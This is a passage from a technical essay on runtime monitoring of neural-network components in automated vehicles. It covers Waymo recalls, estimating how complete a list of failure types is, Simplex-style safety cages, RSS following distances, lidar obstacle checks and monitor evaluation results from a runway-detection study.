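A recall over flooded roads shows that a car can detect a hazard and still respond unsafely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. None of the five detector errors describes this failure. As a temporary measure, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This put such situations outside the ODD, where a rule based on maps and weather can exclude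 them.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In the May cases, Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

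*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles, but it has no final remedy yet. Waymo's other recall that day followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car had obeyed the officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

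Waymo does not say in any of the four reports that a neural network was at fault, and the cause field is empty in each. The reports are therefore evidence about driving systems that contain learned components, and only indirectly about the components. They also don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

The recalls fit the distinction between outputs and inputs. Anyone listing what a robotaxi must not do would include hitting a gate, passing a stopped school bus and driving into roadworks. But the circumstances that led to these failures were surprising, such as a change in prediction that activated an old feature.

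### What a list can still do

Engineers who favour lists can point to the same recalls as evidence that listing a failure can be useful even when nobody understands its cause. Each failure, once known, became an entry that Waymo could act on for the whole fleet. The correction for school buses took 12 days to reach every affected car, and the flood restrictions began on the day of the incident, before anyone had a final remedy.

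Engineers can also use structured analysis to find many entries for the list before an accident reveals them. According to Salay and Czarnecki, an early version of ISO 21448, the standard for harm without a malfunction, suggested classes of performance limitation for engineers to use as triggers in test scenarios. Low sun or spray from a truck could be such a trigger, or triggering condition. Ferreira and colleagues want the monitor tested against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that detects errors well under one threat may do badly under another.

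The runway study shows how engineers can test a condition they have listed. Dario and colleagues took 2,212 test images and applied five kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and sensor noise, each at three levels of severity. This produced 33,180 new images for which they already knew the right answer. An engineer who lists "fog" can therefore measure how well the detector and its monitor work in artificial fog of three densities. This is much better than no test, though the results may not apply to a foggy morning with headlights.

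Datasets can grow in the same way. The National Academies regard a continuous loop as a requirement for systems that encounter new things on the road. In this loop, the operator detects the novelty, collects examples, retrains the network and adapts the rest of the system to it. Lists and datasets reduce what is unknown, but engineers also need to know how much remains unknown.

### Why the last entries take so long

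Engineers can judge how complete a list of failures is by recording how often the fleet meets a type that isn't on it yet. If that happens less and less per kilometre, the unknown part is shrinking. The length of the list is weak evidence of completeness, because nobody knows how long the complete list would be.

Suppose failures of type i occur at random, on average λᵢ times per kilometre. After D kilometres, the chance that this type has never occurred is e^(−λᵢD). Adding up all types gives the expected rate at which new ones appear:

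R(D) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢD)

R is also the rate at which failures would still occur if engineers removed every type seen so far. They can consider the list long enough when R, counting only dangerous failures, falls below the rate they will tolerate.

How fast R falls depends on how the failures are distributed. For example, two invented fleets both start with 40 failures per million kilometres. In the first, 40 types of failure each occur once per million kilometres. The second has a long tail of many very rare types. Ten types each occur once per million kilometres, 100 once per 10 million, 1,000 once per 100 million and 10,000 once per billion.

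| Distance driven | New types per million km, 40 common types | New types per million km, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 million km | 0.002 | 23 |
| 100 million km | practically 0 | 13 |
| 1 billion km | practically 0 | 4 |

After ten million kilometres, the first fleet's list of failure types is practically complete. The second fleet has revealed about 268 of its 11,110 types over the same distance, and the unseen types cause more than half of all its failures. After that, each tenfold increase in distance removes only another nine or ten failures per million kilometres.

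Engineers can estimate R without knowing the individual rates. The expected number of types that occur exactly once in D kilometres is D × R(D), so they can divide the number of one-off types by the distance, which is known as the Good–Turing estimate. A list with many one-off types is therefore a sign that many other types are missing. In the second fleet, about 226 of the 268 types would have occurred only once in 10 million kilometres, which gives 22.6 per million kilometres.

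Learned components are likely to have a long tail of rare failures. According to the National Academies, training tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, so the error rate is highest where examples are scarcest. Collecting more data helps least with these rare cases, because a fleet has to drive a long way to record even a few.

Real fleets also violate two assumptions behind the formula. One is that the software stays the same. The school bus problem began with an update, and each new release can introduce types of failure that earlier driving could not have revealed. If engineers count kilometres driven on the old version as evidence for the new one, they will underestimate R.

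The other assumption is that everyone agrees on what counts as one type of failure. If "enters a closed freeway lane" is one type, Waymo's incidents in October and November 2026 added nothing new to the list. If a missed closure sign and a gap between cones are separate types, some of those incidents may have been of a new type. A company could make its curve flatten by using broader categories. Waymo's recall reports are not enough to tell whether the curve is flattening, because they include neither the distance driven nor a full count of failure types. A growing fleet would have more failures even if the rate per kilometre were falling.

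## Can a monitor watch for danger instead of faults?

A monitor can protect a car from a learned component's mistakes without a list of them if it can measure how close the car is to a crash and take over in time. Engineers call such a monitor a safety cage. It compares the vehicle's state, or the action the component proposes, with a safety limit, and responds the same way whatever caused the error. E-Gas does this for engine torque. In traffic, the limit is usually a distance or a time to collision. A safety cage works well when a network only controls acceleration and braking, but much less well when the cage also relies on a network to measure that distance or time.

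### From Simplex to the safety cage

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, was meant for factories and weapons systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose manager refused to install a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had brought production down. Simplex lets new software run under supervision, even though nobody can list in advance the bugs it might contain.

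The supervision depends on sorting the plant's states into three groups: operational states, which the plant needs to do its job; mishap states, which involve damage or injury; and hazardous states, which lie in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap, such as the distance to the edge for someone walking near a cliff. The monitor's rules refer only to what can be observed from outside the controller, namely its inputs, its commands and the state of the plant, so a neural network can run under the same rules as any other program.

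In the demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control software. They could insert any bug, but the pendulum's control never got worse. This is good evidence that the method doesn't need a fault list. A pendulum is an easy case, though, because a sensor can measure its angle directly.

Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. For example, a fast, untrusted program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether all the items are there and in order. If they aren't, a slow but proven program sorts the list again. The scheme is useful because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

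*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies Simplex to neural networks. The network is the high-performance controller and is normally in charge. A monitor switches between it and a simpler safe controller, and must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For a pendulum, the paper estimates the region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to restore balance. Once the pendulum leaves that region, switching is likely to be too late.

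This region depends on the pendulum and the safe controller, so engineers can calculate it without analysing the network. Nesti and colleagues could not easily write equations covering every unsafe situation for a small rover, so they used a safety envelope with limits on quantities such as speed and the distance to nearby obstacles. In both experiments, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component.

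Two practical problems remain even in these small systems. First, the software that runs neural networks is large and its timing varies, so Nesti and colleagues keep the monitor and the safe controller in an isolated part of the computer. There, a late or missing answer from the network can also trigger a switch to the safe controller. Second, alternating between the two controllers can make the system unstable. A common remedy is to return control to the network only when the state is well inside the limit.

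Carmakers became more interested in the idea as neural networks began to drive cars. Borg and colleagues recommended safety cages after a series of workshops with the Swedish automotive industry. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trace the automotive version to Heckemann and colleagues, who proposed using the car's sensors to monitor a black-box system's surroundings and restricting the system's actions in critical situations. Adler and colleagues later proposed five safety cages based on the ASILs of ISO 26262.

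### A switching rule for following traffic

Kuutti and colleagues trained a network to control a car's speed on a simulated highway. Their cages calculate two quantities from the gap to the vehicle ahead:

- time headway = gap / own speed
- time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time to collision and headway can each catch danger that the other misses. Two cars driving bumper to bumper at the same speed have no closing speed, so the time to collision shows no danger, but the headway is tiny. A fast car coming up behind a slow one may still have an acceptable headway when the time to collision is already short.

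Each cage sets a minimum amount of braking. The headway cage requires no braking above 1.6 seconds, 20 percent of full braking at 1.6 seconds, 50 percent at 1 second and full braking at 0.5 seconds. The collision cage starts requiring braking at 2.5 seconds, and requires 50 percent at 1.5 seconds and full braking at 1 second. Between these points, the minimum rises linearly as the time falls.

Suppose the car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 30 metres behind a truck doing 15 m/s, and the network proposes 10 percent braking.

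1. The headway is 30 / 25 = 1.2 seconds, so the headway cage demands 40 percent.
2. The time to collision is 30 / 10 = 3 seconds, so the collision cage demands nothing.
3. The car applies the largest of the three values, 40 percent.

If the network had proposed 60 percent, the car would have braked at 60 percent. The cages set a minimum for braking and the network can brake harder, which makes the handover smoother than a switch between two controllers. Because the cages set only a minimum, they can't stop a network from braking hard for no reason.

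A cage's protection also depends on its thresholds. Kuutti and colleagues chose theirs to prevent collisions while avoiding unnecessary interventions. Suppose a car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s, and its network never brakes. Full braking would stop the car in 39 metres. The collision cage starts to intervene at 62.5 metres, but so gently at first that the car would still hit the queue at about 20 km/h. The cage would have measured everything correctly and followed its rule, but the car would crash because the cage's thresholds suit moving traffic better than stopped traffic.

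### How much distance is enough?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, derives the minimum following distance from explicit assumptions. It assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be large enough to prevent a collision even then:

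d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car ahead. ρ is the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, b the least braking that the car behind will apply, and c the hardest braking of the car ahead.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and braking by the car ahead of at most 8 m/s²:

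- During the response time, the car behind travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The car ahead stops within 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap is smaller, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² or more. As with the torque limit in E-Gas, it doesn't matter why the gap became too small.

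The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the designers assume the car behind will also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum falls from about 40 metres to 13. A large distance is safer in theory, but other drivers will keep moving into the gap.

The cage in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) defines danger differently, as a headway below 0.5 seconds. Learned policies steered connected cars through simulated traffic with few safe opportunities to change lanes. Without the shield, they frequently broke the limit to earn more reward, and some cars crashed. With the shield, the headway stayed above 0.5 seconds in all three training runs. But at 20 m/s that limit is only 10 metres, which is enough if the car behind starts braking within half a second and brakes as hard as the car ahead.

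*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves that a cruise controller is safe as long as each of its actions leaves room for an emergency stop. The gap must be at least the square of the closing speed divided by twice the available braking. With a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. But in the model, the controller chooses the acceleration relative to the car ahead, so the model doesn't include sudden braking by that car. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the closing speed is zero and any gap above zero satisfies the condition.

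For the same two cars at 20 m/s, the proof allows a gap of almost zero, while the lane-changing shield requires 10 metres. The headway cage of Kuutti and colleagues starts braking at 32 metres, and RSS starts at 40 metres. A proof or a perfect record in simulation shows that a cage enforces its definition of danger, but someone still has to judge whether that definition suits the road.

### When the reported distance is wrong

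Suppose a camera system reports the car ahead at 50 metres when it is at 35. Both cars still drive at 20 m/s, so RSS requires a gap of at least 40 metres. The cage compares the reported 50 metres with the required 40 and does not intervene, although the actual gap is too short.

If the car ahead now brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 25 metres, 60 metres from where the car behind was when the braking began. Under the RSS assumptions, the car behind needs 65 metres to stop, so it hits the car ahead at about 24 km/h. If the error stays at 15 metres, the cage will intervene only when the real gap has shrunk to 25 metres. The formula is right and the program runs correctly, but the input is wrong, as with the loose pedal bracket.

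One remedy is a safety margin for measurement errors. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out that underestimating a distance only makes the car drive worse, while overestimating it undermines every safety decision that uses it. They therefore want a strict upper bound on the overestimate, so that designers can assume the worst error is always present. In their evaluation of a laser-based distance sensor (lidar), they allowed an overestimate of 10 centimetres plus 5 percent of the real distance. If the lidar reported 50 metres, the real distance would then be at least 47.5 metres.

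The camera's error in the example is 43 percent, far beyond such a bound. To set a larger margin, designers would need to know how wrong the network can be, and nobody can list the images that produce its worst errors. No margin helps if the network fails to detect the car, because the cage then has no distance to compare.

### What a safety cage needs

A safety cage can replace a list of faults only under three conditions:

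- **A definable danger.** Engineers must be able to express the danger as a limit that a program can check.
- **A trustworthy and independent view of the world.** The cage must be able to measure how close the car is to the limit without repeating the learned component's errors.
- **Enough time and room to recover.** When the cage intervenes, a simple response must still be able to prevent the accident.

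Sha and colleagues already assumed much of this, since their method requires a plant whose state is observable and controllable. For learned control, engineers can often meet all three conditions. The network of Kuutti and colleagues receives distances and speeds as numbers and returns a braking or acceleration command. A cage can use the same numbers. If they come from a radar with known failure modes, engineers can monitor the radar by conventional means and don't need to predict how the network will behave.

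For learned perception, the main difficulty is getting an independent view of the road. If the cage takes its distances from the network it guards, it can catch a bad driving decision based on correct perception, but it can't catch errors in the perception itself.

Danger is also harder to define than in the distance example. A minimum distance would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses or driving into closed freeway lanes, because a car can do either without coming close to another object. Engineers can easily write the rule "do not pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing", but to enforce it the cage would have to recognise the bus and its lights, so it would probably need a learned component of its own.

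A car can run out of time and room to respond even if it does everything right. A driver who changes lanes 15 metres ahead immediately reduces the gap below the RSS minimum. Reachability analysis can help the monitor act earlier by calculating every state the car could reach from its present one. According to Nesti and colleagues, this analysis can need too much memory and computing time for a real-time system, and it scales poorly to complex systems. A cage also assumes that its response is safer than carrying on, but hard braking can cause a crash.

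*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) still recommends safety monitors as a way to rely less on learned components. It adds that designers should not assume different parts fail independently.

### A lidar check without a neural network

Bansal and colleagues tried to give the safety monitor its own way of perceiving the road. They examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an obstacle in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. They concluded that a monitor should focus on whether an obstacle exists.

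That is an easier problem than ordinary object detection, because avoiding a collision doesn't require classifying the obstacle. The monitor needs only the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and the line on the road that the car must not cross. The obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath.

A lidar on the roof sends out laser beams at different vertical angles. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit the ground one behind the other, so a line through the points stays flat. If a beam hits something upright, the line turns steeply upwards. The program marks an obstacle when the line's angle changes by more than 10 degrees. The researchers used the beam angles and the sensor's height to calculate how tall an object must be for the program to be certain to detect it at each distance. For the lidar on Waymo's cars, this height was below half a metre everywhere within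 75 metres.

A conventional driving system with neural networks remains in charge. The safety layer then works as follows:

1. It detects obstacles with the lidar program.
2. It checks whether the main system has also detected each of them.
3. For any obstacle that the main system has missed, it calculates whether the two could collide before the car can stop.
4. If they could, it applies the emergency brake.

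This would probably help with the pedestrian carrying a sheet of cardboard. The neural network may not recognise a person, but the lidar program would detect an upright surface in the road.

Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, counted frame by frame, of which 7,565 posed a collision risk and were not too close for the roof lidar to detect. The automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split in two. The result is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 cases show the same objects in successive frames, so they amount to far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

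They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at between 5 and 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the obstacle from the main system's output. The theory gives a highest safe speed, which depends on the distance D at which the program reliably detects the obstacle, the available braking a and the computing delay L:

v_safe = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the threshold speed was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. It was this low, with a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, because the simulated lidar had fewer beams than Waymo's. The car with the deleted obstacle did exactly as well below that speed as one that braked from the start, but it had more collisions above it.

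The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, and it holds only if the laser beams return to the sensor. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to about a tenth. That would reduce the simulated lidar's range from 100 metres to 10, and the safe speed to about 44 km/h. Dense fog would cut the range to a hundredth, or 1 metre, which is too short to be useful. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can also go undetected. If the main system uses the same lidar, a dirty sensor could disable both the main system and the monitor. The theory doesn't cover the parts of the program that suppress false detections, and the test on Waymo's data counted only misses, so neither shows how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily.

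Even so, this is the clearest case in which a conventional monitor can guard learned perception. It works because the researchers replaced the question "is there a pedestrian?" with a simpler one that geometry can answer, and limited the speed to what the answer allows.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

A group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany has tested cages on real vehicles. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed and steering angle. The zone grows with the braking distance and bends when the car turns. If the lidar detects any obstacle inside it, the car makes an emergency stop. Only a human safety driver, in the car or at a remote control centre, can then release the brake.

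On a test track, the group drove an electric delivery vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the zone and the lidar program until the vehicle always stopped at least 1 metre away. They also filtered out stray lidar points until the vehicle could drive several laps without a needless stop. The tests show that the scheme can work at low speed on a track its designers tuned it for.

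In later work, the group instead used the safe zone to choose which objects a monitor checks. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) compares the output of two neural networks, one for camera images and one for lidar data. Each network lists objects with their class, distance, width and height. The monitor discards objects outside the safe zone, because disagreements about distant objects would cause constant alarms. It then pairs objects from the two lists that match within set thresholds. If an object in either list still has no match after a time limit, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

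The group tested this with a stationary 1:8 scale model car. When a wooden dummy stood inside the zone and only the lidar network detected it, the monitor reported an inconsistency. It reported none when the dummy stood outside the zone, or when both networks detected a traffic light inside the zone. The monitor worked as intended in all three cases, but the car didn't yet react to its output.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the monitor to a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. They required a majority of the perception models to confirm every object in the safe zone. In the test, a box with a poster of a car stood in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network registered some points but assigned no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop.

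Stopping was the right response because the box was a real obstacle. But with only two models, a majority requires both to agree. If they disagree, the monitor can't identify which is wrong, just as a controller with two pedal sensors can't identify the faulty one. The plan to exclude the outlier and continue with the remaining models requires at least three models.

A second monitor in the same car checks for scenes unlike the training data. It stopped the car for an actor lying in the road. The group then retrained the perception network with the recorded scene, and at the next encounter the network recognised the person and the monitor did not trigger. Since the second test largely repeated the scene used for retraining, it provides little evidence about people lying in other positions or places.

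The published tests don't cover the case that matters most for safety, in which all the models miss the same object. The 2024 algorithm treats two empty lists as consistent, so if neither network detects the pedestrian with the cardboard, the monitor reports no problem. Models trained on similar data may well share such misses.

A shared distance error can have the same effect. The monitor uses the reported distance to decide whether an object is in the safe zone. Suppose the zone reaches 40 metres ahead and one network places the car at 50 metres instead of 35. The other network still places it inside the zone, so the monitor detects the mismatch. But if both networks make the error, the car is missing from both lists and the monitor detects no mismatch. In the tests with the model car, both networks took their distances from the same lidar camera, so a fault in that sensor could have caused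 this.

Aslam and colleagues describe their 2026 evaluation as qualitative. They report no rate of missed dangers or false alarms, and they did not test the planned switch to a simpler perception system without neural networks. They plan to measure performance on public roads next.

The change between 2023 and 2026 also moved the cage away from the Simplex idea. The earlier version stops the car if there is an obstacle in the zone, while the later one stops it if the models' outputs differ on what is in the zone. Checking for agreement is easier than checking for danger, and it lets the car drive near objects it has identified correctly. But it depends much more on the learned components the cage is supposed to guard.

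### Plausibility checks on detected objects

Plausibility checks can also be rules about detected objects, such as Salay and Czarnecki's height limit for pedestrians. The table gives three common types, with invented limits.

| Check | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A passenger car is 1.4 to 2.2 m wide | Boxes far too large or small for their class or distance | A false object of normal size |
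| Speed | A pedestrian moves at no more than 12 m/s | Sudden jumps in position | An error that stays constant |
| Continuity | An object in plain view does not vanish | Boxes that flicker or disappear | An object never detected at all |

The size check can sometimes reveal a wrong distance, because an object's real width is proportional to its width in the image multiplied by its distance. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 35 metres away but the system reports 50 metres, the calculated width is 2.57 metres. This exceeds the limit of 2.2 metres, so the detection fails the check.

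This check works only if the distance comes from something other than the car's apparent size. Some camera systems estimate distance from apparent size by assuming that a car has a typical width. The calculated width then always equals the assumed one, and the check passes however wrong the distance is. The check can also miss an error if the network labels the car a truck, because 2.57 metres is close to a normal truck width.

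The speed check would miss the same error if it stayed at 15 metres. Speed comes from the change in distance between frames, so a constant error cancels out and the car appears to move normally. The check is better at catching jumps. If a pedestrian's position changes by 4 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is 40 m/s, so either the position is wrong or the system has confused two people.

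Continuity is hard to define because a person can disappear from view behind a parked van, so the monitor has to track which parts of the scene are hidden. Many systems keep a lost object in memory for a short time. A longer memory bridges more gaps but also retains more objects that are no longer there. The A330's 1.2-second hold shows that even a simple memory can interact badly with an unexpected pattern of errors.

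Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject real objects that look unusual. Aslam and colleagues plan a fallback that applies fixed size limits to groups of lidar points and represents pedestrians as cylinders. A person lying in the road may not fit a shape meant for someone standing, and they did not run their lying-pedestrian test with the fallback. It is therefore safer for a monitor to treat an implausible detection as an unknown obstacle than to delete it. A "pedestrian" measured as 3 metres tall, for example, may be a real person whose distance was estimated wrongly.

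Plausibility checks also combine well with other monitors. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, whose safety cage tests whether a situation is consistent with the laws of physics. It also has a learned anomaly detector, which examines camera images where the system has already detected a possible pedestrian.

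## Can a monitor tell when the learned component is wrong?

Monitors built for neural networks can detect some wrong outputs, but so far they miss too many and reject too many correct ones. In a 2026 experiment on runway detection, three monitors together caught about half of the images the network got wrong, but also rejected almost two-fifths of those it got right.

These monitors check the network's inputs, internal values and outputs, sometimes along with readings from other sensors, against design limits or statistics from the training data. Unlike a safety cage, they don't need an independent measurement of danger, so they could work where no second sensor can determine what is in the road.

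Dario and colleagues sort them into three families, one for each class of dangerous input:

- ODD monitors check whether the operating conditions are those the system was designed for.
- OOD monitors check whether the input resembles the training data.
- OMS monitors check the network's internal values or outputs for signs of an error.

Other researchers often use the name "OOD detector" for monitors in the last two families. Dario and colleagues use it only for monitors that examine the input alone, because an unusual value inside the network could come from an unusual image or from an error in processing an ordinary one.

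SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system with a learned anomaly detector, is an early example of such a monitor in a complete system. In *SMIRK* (2022), Socha, Borg and Henriksson described its implementation in a driving simulator, with a radar, a single camera and an object-detection network. They published the training data and a full safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). The safety case covers only a restricted ODD, and they assumed compliance with ISO 26262 instead of demonstrating it.

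### One algorithm from each family

The ODD monitor in the runway experiment is a set of range checks. Besides the distance and descent angle, it checks that the lateral angle is within 4 degrees of the approach path, roll and yaw are within 10 degrees of zero, and pitch is between level and 8 degrees nose-down. If the aircraft is banked at 12 degrees, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it. In a real aircraft, the values would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, so a faulty camera couldn't distort them. Engineers can verify these checks like any conventional check, but they can't detect an error the network makes when every value is within range.

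The OOD monitor uses four properties of the whole image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.

1. Engineers calculate the four properties for every training image.
2. They fit a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1 percent.
4. In operation, the monitor rejects any image with at least one property outside its limits.

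If the brightness limits are 0.25 and 0.80, the monitor rejects an image with a brightness of 0.85 even if the runway is perfectly clear. It also rejects some ordinary images by design. If the limits on each of four independent properties exclude 1 percent of these images, about 4 percent (1 − 0.99⁴) fail at least one test. Adding properties makes the monitor sensitive to more kinds of trouble but also raises this share.

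The OMS monitor uses box abstraction. For each detected object, the network produces a row of numbers in the last layer before its output. Engineers collect these rows from the training images, keep only those from correct detections, and group similar rows. For each group, they record the lowest and highest value of each number, which define the smallest box that contains the group. In operation, the monitor flags any detection whose row lies outside every box.

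Suppose each detection has only two numbers. In one group of correct detections, the first number lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 7 and 8. In another group, the first lies between 8 and 9 and the second between 1 and 2. A new detection with the values 3 and 7.5 falls in the first group's box and passes. One with the values 6 and 5 falls in neither box, so the monitor flags it. If the engineers had drawn a single box around both groups, it would have run from 2 to 9 and from 1 to 8, and the second detection would have passed too.

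Incorrect detections in the training data can stretch the boxes in the same way. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined a network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Many of these were outliers that made the boxes much larger. Across 54 tests, leaving out such images slightly raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught, from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

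Box abstraction needs no list of faults and no retraining of the network, and it runs quickly. But its boxes enclose features of detected objects, so if the network detects nothing, there are no features to compare.

Other OMS monitors apply a threshold to the network's confidence score, run several networks and measure how much their answers vary, or check whether the size or continuity of detected objects is plausible. Confidence is the simplest signal to use, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

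### Three numbers for a monitor

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error, so the number of errors caught isn't enough to judge it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor
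- availability cost = progress of the mission without the monitor − progress with it

"Safety" and "progress" here are scores that engineers assign to what happens after each output. In the simplest scoring, which Dario and colleagues use, each wrong output that the system accepts counts as one unit of hazard, and each correct output it rejects counts as one unit of lost progress. The safety gain is then the share of all images whose outputs are wrong and rejected, and the residual hazard is the share whose outputs are wrong and accepted.

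Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the component alone. A monitor can only move errors from residual hazard to safety gain, so the sum must be the same for any two monitors tested on the same network and images. Readers can check published tables by comparing these sums.

Unlike the simple scoring, the general definitions allow for errors that are harmless, such as missing a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. They also allow for false alarms that are dangerous, such as one that makes the car brake hard on a motorway, so a bad monitor can have a negative safety gain. Guerin and colleagues caution that the results hold only for the network and the ODD tested.

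### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tuned it on 1,458 images of five others. They tested it on 2,212 images of another 79 runways, with one runway in each image. Using different runways in each set matters because images of the same runway are so alike that the network could otherwise have recognised its training examples.

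The monitors worked in sequence. The ODD and OOD monitors examined each case before the network ran, and the OMS monitor checked the network's output. The researchers counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. The table restates their results per 1,000 images and adds the share of alarms that were justified.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Justified alarms |
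|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 | 26% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors raised 408 alarms per 1,000 images, of which 97, or about one in four, were justified. The network was wrong on 105 of the 592 images they accepted, an error rate of 17.7 percent, compared with 20.2 percent without any monitor.

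Rejecting 408 of every 1,000 images at random would catch, on average, 82 of the 202 that were wrong. The three monitors together rejected as many and caught 97. Individually, the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance, because 22 and 21 percent of their alarms were justified and 20 percent of all images were wrong. The OMS monitor did nearly twice as well as chance but caught only a fifth of the errors.

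The monitors caught partly different errors. Their separate gains add up to 127 per 1,000, and together they reached 97, so the overlap was modest. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the families complement each other, but their false alarms also add up.

The test was somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the design limits even when the network works correctly outside them. The test set included images from outside the approach cone, so the monitor triggered more often than it would on a normal approach. The test may also have been unfair to the OOD monitor, which learned its limits only from images inside the cone.

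If the network made fewer errors, a smaller share of the alarms would be justified. The three monitors rejected 48 percent of the images the network got wrong and 39 percent of those it got right. If these rates stayed the same and the network were wrong on only 2 percent of images, 1,000 images would produce about 10 justified alarms and 382 unjustified ones, so only one alarm in 40 would be justified. To be useful with a good network, a monitor needs a far lower rate of false alarms than any monitor in this experiment had.

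Many of the missed errors were probably images in which the network drew no box. The network found 78.1 percent of the runways, and 86.9 percent of its boxes were correct. Per 1,000 images, that means 219 missed runways but only about 118 false boxes, so at least 101 images had no box. This estimate is rough, because 219 missed runways don't exactly match 202 wrong images, but the OMS monitor caught only 40 errors per 1,000 images, so it can't have flagged all the empty results.

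A landing aircraft inside the approach cone must have a runway in view, so a detector that finds no runway there is always wrong, and a monitor can catch the error with an ordinary rule. A car's monitor has no such rule for pedestrians, because when the detector finds none, there are usually none on the road.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use.

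### Noise and frosted glass

In a second experiment, the researchers used the artificially corrupted images described earlier. The corruption left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so they tested only the OOD and OMS monitors. The table gives some results, again per 1,000 images.

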